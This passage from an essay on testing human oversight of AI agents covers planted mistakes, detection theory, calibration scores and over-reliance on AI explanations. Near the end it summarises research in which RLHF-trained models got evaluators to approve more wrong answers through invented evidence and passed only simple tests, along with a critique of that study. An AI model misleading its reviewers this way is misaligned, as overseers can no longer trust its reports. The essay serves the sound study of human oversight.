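For the experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command and 910 approved it.

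Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so calculating d' requires an assumption. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so suppose that the testers rejected 3% of the harmless ones. The 3% is an assumption and not a result of the experiment. It gives

d' = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

A person with a d' of 0.8, shown a dangerous and a harmless command side by side, would pick out the dangerous one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. On this assumption, the testers had some ability to recognise danger but rarely rejected anything. With the same d', they would have caught nearly half of the dangerous commands if they had been willing to reject 20% of the harmless ones. The estimate of d' depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate, though. A rate of 1% would make d' about 1.2, and a rate of 10% would make it about 0.2.

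Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. More dangerous commands therefore get through later in a session, but the reason depends on the false-alarm rate, which is how often testers reject harmless commands. If that rate stayed at 3%, d' fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, meaning testers became much worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. If it fell to 0.5%, d' stayed at about 0.9, meaning testers had only become more willing to approve commands of either kind.

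Each tester encountered only one planted command, so the results can't show how ability varied from person to person. Perhaps every tester had about a one in seven chance of noticing, or perhaps one tester in seven read every prompt and the others read none. An organisation would have to plant several commands in each person's work to find out. The comparison of early and late prompts also involves different testers, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when each tester encountered the command.

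Anthropic ran this study, and a low score for people helped its case for the automated check. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. A person with nothing to lose may approve, perhaps reasonably, a command she would refuse on her own machine. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual. Developers at work might therefore catch dangerous commands more or less often than the testers did. Even if they caught them three times as often, they would still approve most of them.

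Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. It let through only 6 that the testers rejected. These figures also don't include a false-alarm rate, which anyone would need to decide whether a classifier should replace the reviewer.

### Errors that people know are there

Anthropic's testers had no particular reason to expect a dangerous command. In a November 2026 experiment, Oertel and colleagues told people to look for errors, so the results come closer to showing what people can find when they are trying.

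The 35 participants, who were students, university staff and professional developers, worked with three small programming tasks in Java. One task was to calculate an invoice from the customer type and order size. Each participant solved one task alone and another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. The experimenter then put four errors into each program the participant had produced and showed them a ready-made solution to the third task that contained five errors. Some errors changed a number by one or swapped a plus for a minus, and others reversed a condition. The programs still compiled, so participants had to follow the logic to find the errors. They could read the task description but had no AI or other outside help.

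| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error found | Wrong markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 3 of 127 |
| Made with the AI assistant | 80% | 41.6 seconds | 4 of 116 |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 17 of 134 |

The times come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and tasks. The simple averages are longer but fall in the same order. One sentence in the paper has the comparison backwards, with participants taking 268% longer to find an error in their own code than in unseen code. They took 2.68 times as long in the unseen code, which is 168% longer.

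The difference between the participants' own code and the code they made with AI is modest, at about 12 errors out of 140. Searching the AI-assisted code for errors took only half a minute longer, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). Using the assistant also cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15. On a small task, a developer might reasonably accept that trade-off if a missed error would do little harm.

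A reviewer of an agent's work is usually in the same position as the participants who had not seen the code before. Those participants missed a third of the errors, and about one in eight of the places they marked was not an error, even though they knew there were errors and the programs were short enough to read in a few minutes. A reviewer with a 600-line pull request doesn't know whether it contains any errors.

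Some of the advantage of familiar code came from memory. Participants said they remembered the original for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code and 34.3% of those in the AI-assisted code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension. Planted mistakes test comprehension better when reviewers have never seen the correct version, because they can't find a mistake by remembering the original.

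The participants rated their understanding of each program from 1 to 5 before they learned about the search for errors, and each extra point went with about 20% less time per error (plausibly anywhere from 1% to 35%). In Hase and Bansal's experiment, by contrast, students' ratings of explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly. Oertel and colleagues' participants had just got their programs to work, so they may have had better grounds for judging. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings scored their own code and the AI-assisted code the same, so a manager who relied on those scores would have missed many of the differences.

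We can't calculate d' from these results because participants could mark any place in the code and there was no fixed number of sound items to reject. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes the same difficulty with slides of cervical cells. One slide can hold thousands of cells, and a specialist may correctly mark one, overlook another and wrongly mark a third. In such cases, researchers plot the number of false alarms instead of a rate. Someone testing code reviewers could likewise report the share of planted mistakes each reviewer found and the number of false alarms per pull request.

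### What airports know about rare threats

Real bombs and guns are so rare at airports that a screener could work for years without learning how well she detects them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. The system records whether the screener caught it and gives her feedback. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

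In a study of one airport, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. This is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but looking for threats is a screener's main task, and screeners know some of the threats they see will be projections.

The hit rate probably also overstates how many real threats screeners would catch, because unrealistic projected threats should be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to judge 600 projected images, and the screeners considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object. Others showed a weapon where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The hit rate can still help an airport compare screeners, since those who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test.

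A software team could have the same problem if its planted mistakes look out of place, for example because they follow a different naming style from the code around them. The team could instead plant mistakes that agents have made before, such as those in its record of past incidents. A screener can meet a minimum hit rate by sending more bags for a search, so the airport should also check false alarms.

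Projected threats also make threats more common, which affects how well people find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people searching images perform much worse when targets are rare. According to Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed about four times the proportion of targets when the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

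Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe describes an experiment in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also spread those 100 cases over several months of normal hospital work. Only three or four in every thousand women screened have breast cancer, so the added cases hardly changed how rare cancer was. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers during normal work, more than twice the rate when half of the cases showed cancer. They also raised somewhat fewer false alarms.

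When hits and false alarms both fall, the simplest explanation is that people have raised their threshold for reporting a target. This is partly sensible, since most suspicions are wrong when nearly everything is harmless. But people also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that nothing is there.

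A shift in threshold can also distort d'. Sterchi and colleagues told professional screeners to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Among those who followed the instruction, the hit rate for familiar threats rose from 79% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 9% to 25%. Their d' fell from 2.25 to 2.01, although they were probably no worse at recognising threats. The likely reason is that some threats are much easier to see than others, so suspicion varies more widely for bags with threats than for harmless ones. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a version that allows for this:

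dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of suspicion for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with threats. They put this ratio at about 0.5. If s is 1, the formula gives d'. If s is 0.5 and the false-alarm rate is 3%, as assumed, Anthropic's testers would score about −0.2, which is worse than chance, even though they would have rejected dangerous commands more than four times as often as harmless ones. Sterchi and colleagues warn that 0.5 may not suit cases where detection is poor. The d' of 0.8 is therefore only a rough guide, even if the assumed false-alarm rate is right.

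Adding targets can help people find them. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they detected threats better in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Chen and Howe note that the benefit of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen searches.

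Chen and Howe asked volunteers to search images for a letter or a blurred disc. They added images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Volunteers knew about the added images and got feedback on them. They found more of the targets in the original images but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing gain in d', a measure of how well they could tell images with a target from those without. The volunteers were not radiologists, so the result may not carry over to hospitals. It does suggest that planted mistakes can make reviewers more suspicious without improving their judgment.

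The planted mistakes also need to resemble the ones that matter. In an earlier experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people found a rare tool more often if other tools appeared frequently, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. A reviewer who often meets planted spelling errors may also get no better at noticing a command that erases a database. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening. They found that each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered detection by about the same amount, and that players were very poor at finding the rarest items.

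A tester therefore has to decide what she wants to know before choosing how many mistakes to plant. If she puts a mistake in every other pull request, she will learn what reviewers can find when they expect mistakes. She can't assume they will find as much in an ordinary week, when a serious mistake might appear once in several hundred changes.

### Did she overlook the mistake or fail to recognise it?

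Planted mistakes can measure attention instead of understanding. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for signs of lung cancer. The researchers had placed an image of a gorilla in one scan, and only four of the radiologists reported it. The other 20 also knew what a gorilla looks like, but they were concentrating on small white nodules, and the gorilla was large and black.

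A person can also look straight at a threat and not know what it is. Half of the threats that Sterchi and colleagues showed to screeners came from the airport's training system, and the other half were new to them. Under normal instructions, eye tracking showed that screeners looked directly at 71% of the familiar threats and 74% of the new ones. They caught 79% of the familiar threats but 58% of the new ones. They could notice some threats without looking directly at them, which may be why they caught more of the familiar threats than they looked at. Since they looked at both kinds about equally often, they probably missed more of the new threats because they didn't recognise them. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* points out that many objects look very different in an X-ray, which is why screeners need initial and repeated training.

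In Anthropic's experiment, a tester who approved the dangerous command may not have read it, or may have read it without seeing the danger. Testers caught the command less often after 50 prompts, which suggests that attention was at least part of the problem, because people don't forget what a command does during a session. But even early on, most testers approved the command, and some of them may not have understood it. Anthropic could have learned more by showing other testers the same command by itself and asking them what it would do.

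A tester can separate the two causes by planting both obvious and subtle mistakes. In the payment code, she might change `order.total` to `order.total * 2` on line 3, which charges the customer double. Anyone who reads that line carefully should notice the mistake. For a subtle mistake in another review, she might move line 1 into the loop. The code still looks natural, and only a reviewer who understands why every attempt must share one identifier will see the fault.

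| Doubled charge | Identifier created inside the loop | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Missed | She did not read the code closely |
| Caught | Missed | She read the code but did not understand the identifier's purpose |
| Missed | Caught | She understood the retries but overlooked something simpler |
| Caught | Caught | She read the code and understood this part of it |

One pair of mistakes is too few to judge anyone, but a larger set gives a rough estimate. Let a be the chance that a reviewer reads the faulty lines closely, and u the chance that she recognises a subtle mistake when she does. If she catches every obvious mistake that she reads, then

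hit rate for obvious mistakes = a

hit rate for subtle mistakes = a × u

u is the share of subtle mistakes a reviewer catches divided by the share of obvious ones. Suppose one reviewer catches 16 of 20 obvious mistakes and 6 of 20 subtle ones. Her u is 0.30 / 0.80, or about 0.38. A colleague catches 8 of 20 obvious mistakes and 6 of 20 subtle ones, so his u is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Both miss 14 subtle mistakes, for different reasons. She reads carefully but needs to learn more about the system, while he knows the system well and may have too much to review.

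The estimate assumes that reviewers read the lines with subtle mistakes as closely as those with obvious ones. It also doesn't count false alarms, so it would make a reviewer who rejects a lot of work on a vague suspicion look better than she is. For a more direct check, the tester can return a change to a reviewer who missed its fault, tell her it contains one fault and give her time to look. If she can find and explain it, she probably overlooked it the first time. If she still can't find it, she probably doesn't understand that part of the code well enough.

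The tester should also ask for the reason for each rejection. A reviewer who rejects the altered payment code because "key" is a poor variable name has prevented the double charge without finding the mistake.

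## Does the reviewer know when the work may be wrong?

Even reviewers who know the code well will miss some mistakes. A reviewer who suspects that she hasn't understood the retry loop in the payment code can ask a colleague to check it, and the gap in her knowledge may do no harm. If she feels sure she has understood it, she will approve the change. A tester can find out how well she judges when the work may be wrong by asking her to estimate, with each verdict, how likely it is (from 0 to 100%) that the change has no serious fault.

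A reviewer is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. For example, about 80% of the changes she gives an 80% chance of being sound turn out to be sound. But she could be well calibrated without being able to tell sound changes from faulty ones, so the tester also has to check whether she gives sound changes a higher chance of being sound than faulty ones.

### Scoring ten approvals

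The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, reflects both abilities in one number:

Brier score = mean of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three reviewers approve the same ten changes, of which seven are sound.

| Stated confidence | Calculation | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
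|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every change | (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% for every change | (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) / 10 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the sound changes, 30% for the faulty ones | (7 × 0.10² + 3 × 0.30²) / 10 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 1 |

The tester calculates the calibration error by grouping the changes by stated confidence, finding the gap in each group between that confidence and the share of changes that were sound, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups given more weight. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a reviewer stated higher confidence in a randomly chosen sound change than in a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A reviewer whose confidence is unrelated to whether changes are sound scores 0.5.

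The reviewer who said 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her numbers give a manager no clue about which three changes to check. The one who varied her confidence is less well calibrated, because everything she gave 90% was sound and everything she gave 30% was faulty. She is still far more useful. (She should also have held back the three faulty changes, since she herself thought them more likely to be wrong than right.)

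The Brier score combines the two abilities as follows, where b is the share of judgements that were right:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + miscalibration − separation

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share that were right at that level of confidence. Separation is the average squared gap between that share and b. With seven of ten right, b(1 − b) is 0.21. A reviewer who says 95% every time adds 0.06 for miscalibration and subtracts nothing for separation. The reviewer who varied her confidence adds 0.03 for miscalibration but subtracts the full 0.21 for separation.

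The score also rewards honesty. If a reviewer believes that a change has a chance p of being sound but states q, she can expect to score

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term disappears only when q equals p, so she can't improve her expected score by bluffing or by hedging.

### Confidence in having understood a text

Psychologists studied a similar ability in readers long before AI assistants existed. They call it metacomprehension and measure it by comparing people's confidence with their test results, as *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) describes. In a typical experiment, people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each, and then take the tests. The researchers calculate the correlation between each person's predictions and scores.

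The correlation between readers' predicted scores and their actual scores is weak. Reviews from Maki's in 1998 onwards report an average of about 0.27, where 1 would be perfect, and a 2020 meta-analysis by Prinz and colleagues found 0.24. Many of these studies use a coefficient called gamma, which compares texts in pairs. A gamma of 0.27 means that when two texts differed in both predicted and actual score, the reader correctly predicted which score would be higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

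A low correlation differs from the illusion of explanatory depth, because a person can rate her understanding modestly and still not know which texts she has misunderstood. A reviewer with the same weakness couldn't reliably tell which pull requests in her queue needed a second look.

The method may make people look worse than they are. *Metacomprehension*, a review article in a psychology journal, calls people's accuracy "quite poor" but argues that the usual procedure may keep it low, and describes another procedure that people did well with. Short tests are one possible cause of low correlations. If half the variation in scores on a five-question test is luck, a true correlation of 0.38 will show up as 0.27.

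Being good at a task doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, a meta-analysis with 2,406 participants, found that people who learned better were slightly worse at telling which items they had learned. They remembered more of the items they had expected to forget. These judgements were about memory rather than code, but a team's strongest reviewer may not be the one whose doubts are most informative.

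### Judging an AI's answers

An assisted reviewer often has to decide whether to believe what a language model tells her. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

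The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they read from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities. The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of participants who read the ordinary explanations had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, so very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful reached these readers.

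Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Some of the overestimate may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a wide spread of model confidence, so they probably included a larger share of hard questions than the full set has, and the two models were right only 55% and 50% of the time. Someone with a fair idea of how these models usually perform would have been overconfident on this selection. Overconfidence can't explain the low AUCs, though, because a person who is too confident about every answer can still be more confident about the right ones.

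In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants were more confident the longer the explanation was, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest. An agent's long explanation of a code change may likewise make a reviewer more confident in it without helping her see whether it works.

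Experienced engineers might do better, because most of the participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, the participants were right in 33% of cases and the model in 39%. Still, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers in it. The questions were also short and the models are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how well a reviewer would judge a current agent's pull request.

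### Judging one's own results

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge their own performance with AI. In their first study, 246 people worked through 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT, and had to send it at least one message per problem. On average, they answered 13.0 problems correctly but estimated that they had got 16.5 right. Their average confidence was almost as high when they were wrong (77%) as when they were right (82%).

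This study had no comparison group, so it used 3,543 people from an earlier study who had solved the same problems without AI. In that comparison, the AI users overestimated themselves more. The second study included people working with and without AI, and promised participants extra money for accurately estimating their scores.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average guess | Overestimate | AUC |
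|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 0.61 |

People without AI overestimated their scores by just as much, so the headline of Aalto University's summary of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is too strong. The paper's own title fits the evidence better, because ChatGPT helped people solve more problems but didn't help them judge how many they had solved.

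The comparison looks less favourable to AI if we count errors. The people with ChatGPT thought they had made about 2.9 errors but had made 6.7, so their estimate was 43% of the actual number. Those without AI estimated 6.4 and had made 10.3, so theirs was 62%. Errors a reviewer doesn't expect are the dangerous ones, because she has no reason to look for them.

The groups may also have differed in how seriously they took the task. Fernandes and colleagues started with 250 people in each group but excluded 43 from the group without AI and only 5 from the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly. If careless people were harder to spot when they used ChatGPT, more of them will have stayed in that group.

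Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more in both studies, although the correlation was only about 0.2 and people had rated their own knowledge. The best performers in the first study also overestimated. All 22 of them scored 16, and their average guess was 17.7.

People can also underestimate themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 participants in an experiment to predict their scores on a final test marked out of six. Participants scored an average of 0.9 points higher than they predicted in the group without AI, and 0.5 points higher in a group with only an AI assistant. The differences between the five groups could easily be due to chance. A company therefore can't correct its reviewers' confidence by subtracting a fixed amount taken from someone else's experiment.

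### Confidence in being able to check

A reviewer may also misjudge whether she can check an AI's answer at all. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) report a 32.2-point gap that appears to measure this in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. They surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. People who used ChatGPT said whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

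The share of correct answers fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest, participants' belief in the solution exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 points. Fewer participants thought they could prove the answer than believed it, a gap of 13.8 points, so some recognised that they were taking it on trust.

But nobody tested whether the participants could check a solution. The 32.2 points are the difference between confidence and objective performance on the problems, not between confidence in checking and skill at checking. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later studies could test whether people find the errors in deliberately wrong AI solutions. That would be a planted-mistake test with a confidence question added.

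The gap is a rough measure even of overconfidence. Only ChatGPT users answered the confidence questions, so the figures for confidence and accuracy may describe different people. The participants were volunteers, the group changed between surveys, and there was no comparison group. In the last survey, one person could shift a percentage by more than four points. Given its size and design, the study justifies little more than running a proper test of checking.

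### Good scores for bad reasons

All these measures require someone to know the right answers, and in ordinary work nobody does at first. Faults that the team misses make overconfident reviewers look better calibrated than they are. Suppose a reviewer approves 100 changes with 95% confidence in each. Fifteen contain serious faults, but the team discovers only five. According to the team's records, she was right 95% of the time and is perfectly calibrated, but she was actually right only 85% of the time.

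A tester can avoid this by using changes whose faults she already knows, including planted faults. But that makes calibration harder to measure. If 95% of ordinary changes are sound but only half of the test changes are, a reviewer who starts from her everyday experience will look badly overconfident. The tester can tell reviewers roughly how many faults to expect, or rely on the AUC, which doesn't change if a reviewer is too confident about every change by the same amount.

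Hedging is another way to look good. The reviewer who gave 70% to every change was perfectly calibrated only because she knew roughly how many changes were sound. If 95% of changes are sound, saying 95% every time gives a Brier score of 0.05, which looks excellent but takes no more skill. The tester should compare the score with what a reviewer would get by always stating the overall share:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (b(1 − b))

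This has the same purpose as the correction for guessing. Both reviewers who gave every change the average percentage get a score of 0, while the one who gave 90% to sound changes and 30% to faulty ones gets 0.84.

Small tests can mislead as well. If a person whose true AUC is 0.62 gets 13 answers right and 7 wrong, their measured AUC has a standard error of about 0.13. Scores in Fernandes and colleagues' studies varied from person to person by about that much. Fernandes and colleagues say that the confidence of 36 participants in the first study was no better than random, but luck alone could have put about that many below 0.5. With 200 questions in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 0.04. An AUC also requires at least one right and one wrong answer, which excluded 303 of the 704 participants in *Designing Against Deskilling*.

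As in prediction tests, a reviewer can score well by relying on clues. For example, they may know that large pull requests fail more often or that the agent struggles with databases. These clues won't help if the tester chooses sound and faulty changes of similar size and type.

### Asking before the AI's view appears

The AI's own confidence is the easiest clue for a reviewer to use. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin some explanations with "I am sure" and others with "I am not sure", regardless of the models' internal confidence. Participants were more confident when the explanation began with "I am sure". They gave their estimates after reading the explanation, so those estimates partly reflected the model's tone.

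Reviewers can score better by copying the model's confidence. The researchers simulated a system whose wording matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. Participants' calibration and AUC improved, but their answers did not become more accurate, because they still lacked the knowledge to correct the model. Someone who repeated a model's internal confidence without reading the questions would have had an AUC of about 0.75, compared with the participants' 0.6.

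Following the AI's wording is sensible if that wording is reliable, but it doesn't show what the reviewer herself knows. To measure that, the tester has to ask for her confidence before she sees the AI's review. She first gets the code and the original request, without any AI verdict or summary from the agent that wrote the change. She records a verdict and her confidence in it as a number, then reads the AI's review and records both again.

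Suppose she reviews the version of the payment code that creates a new identifier for each attempt, and she gives it a 60% chance of being sound. After reading the AI's claim that the retries are safe, she raises her estimate to 95%. The change is faulty, so her squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.90. If the AI's review had pointed out the new identifiers and she had dropped to 5%, her error would have fallen to almost zero. Her first estimate would be 60% in both cases, and she can't have copied it from the review because she gave it before seeing the review.

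When scored over many changes, the first numbers measure the reviewer alone, and the second measure the reviewer and the AI together. A company needs the second numbers to know how far to trust its approvals, but they aren't evidence of what its reviewers understand.

Asking first takes time, and a reviewer who has committed herself to 90% may be reluctant to accept a good warning afterwards. It also fails if she consults another assistant or if confident comments in the code reveal the agent's view. The tester can learn more by asking why she is unsure. She may say 60% because pull requests of this size often go wrong, which is a reasonable guess, but if she says it because she doesn't know whether the bank recognises a repeat by its identifier or by the order, she has found the question that decides whether the customer pays twice.

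## Does AI assistance improve understanding or only decisions?

A reviewer who reads an AI's warning about the new identifiers in the payment code will probably reject the change, and she will be right. She may have learned how the bank recognises a repeated request, or she may just have believed the warning. Either way, the company avoids the double charge. But if the AI misses the same fault next week, she is likely to catch it only if she understood the warning.

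### Comparing reviewers with and without help

Suppose an AI reviewer gives the right verdict on 90% of code changes, and people working alone are right about 75% of them. An assisted reviewer who accepts every AI verdict will score 15 percentage points higher than her unaided colleagues, even though she catches none of the AI's errors.

Her colleagues would catch most of those errors. The AI misjudges 10 out of 100 changes. People working alone judge 7 or 8 of those 10 correctly if they find them no harder than the rest. They score lower overall because they also misjudge 22 or 23 of the 90 changes that the AI gets right.

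Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its right verdicts that a reviewer accepts, and w the share of its wrong verdicts that she overrules. Each change is either sound or faulty, so overruling a wrong verdict always gives the right one. Her accuracy is then

accuracy = ac + (1 − a)w

She does better than the AI alone only if this is greater than a, which means that

w / (1 − c) > a / (1 − a)

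With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so she has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a right one. People who always follow their own judgement overrule 75% of the wrong verdicts and 25% of the right ones, so they are only three times as likely. If the AI improves to 99%, the threshold rises to 99. A company that ranks reviewers by correct decisions will therefore tend to favour those who accept everything, and more so as the AI improves.

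Giving help to some reviewers at random and then testing everyone without it would show whether the help improved their understanding. To see what it did to their decisions, researchers would also have to score the changes that the AI got wrong separately from those it got right. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Help given | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Right overall | Unaided test |
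|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Verdict with a persuasive summary | 98% | 20% | 90% | 45% |
| List of possible faults | 95% | 75% | 93% | 60% |
| Explanation that teaches the code | 95% | 75% | 93% | 80% |

All three kinds of help improve overall accuracy, but the persuasive summary makes reviewers much worse at catching the AI's errors. The list of faults and the explanation lead to equally good decisions. The explanation also improves understanding, but this shows up only when reviewers are tested without help.

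Researchers also need a group that sees the AI's verdict without an explanation. Otherwise they can't tell whether people benefited from the explanation or only from knowing the verdict.

### Explanations that increase agreement

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran most of this trial, but without the unaided test at the end. People recruited online judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. For each task, about 100 people worked alone and about 100 saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups of similar size also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer (for reviews) or a short written argument (for logic questions). The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

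On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time, which was not a reliable difference. The explanation made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong, with little net change. The logic questions showed the same pattern.

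Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation did about 5 points better than those who saw only its answer and confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on this task without help, and so learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every item whether they had been right, whereas a code reviewer may not learn for months, or ever, that she approved a mistake.

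The experiment measured whether people answered correctly, not what they understood about the reviews or the AI. Its explanations were also simpler than the fluent paragraphs a current agent writes, which could be more informative but also more persuasive.

Training can make AI models more persuasive. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and they did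 not know whether the model had produced the work before or after RLHF.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

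The models hardly improved at the tasks. With the first kind of training, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than guessing between the two options. The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained model was better at inventing convincing evidence and at keeping its argument consistent.

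Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to use in training, so they used simple tests instead. They had noticed that people usually check programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in this training. The model that answered questions was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the answer. The model that scored its arguments was given none of the story. Neither had the information to learn which answers were right, so the training could reward only answers that sounded right. The researchers repeated the training for the second row of the table with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the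 scores improve at the expense of accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the original experiment exaggerates the effect of ordinary training. It is less of a problem for the results with human evaluators, which Chandna and colleagues did not try to repeat. People who read the model's arguments approved more wrong answers, whatever made the model more persuasive. A reviewer who relies on an agent's account of its own work could be misled in the same way.

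### Help that makes checking easier

An explanation can also make mistakes easier to see. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance, or how often people accepted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

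On large mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit. Seeing the route made no clear difference on smaller mazes, which people could solve more easily themselves. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance, presumably because they took so much work to trace through the maze. Another version showed the route as a line that turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw that version accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it.

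Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by costs and benefits. People check the AI when checking seems worth the effort, and over-reliance also fell when they offered participants 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer. The same reasoning can be put in numbers for code review. Let p be the chance that a change is faulty, d the chance that a check finds the fault, and L the time the team loses if the fault gets through. A check that takes time t is worthwhile if

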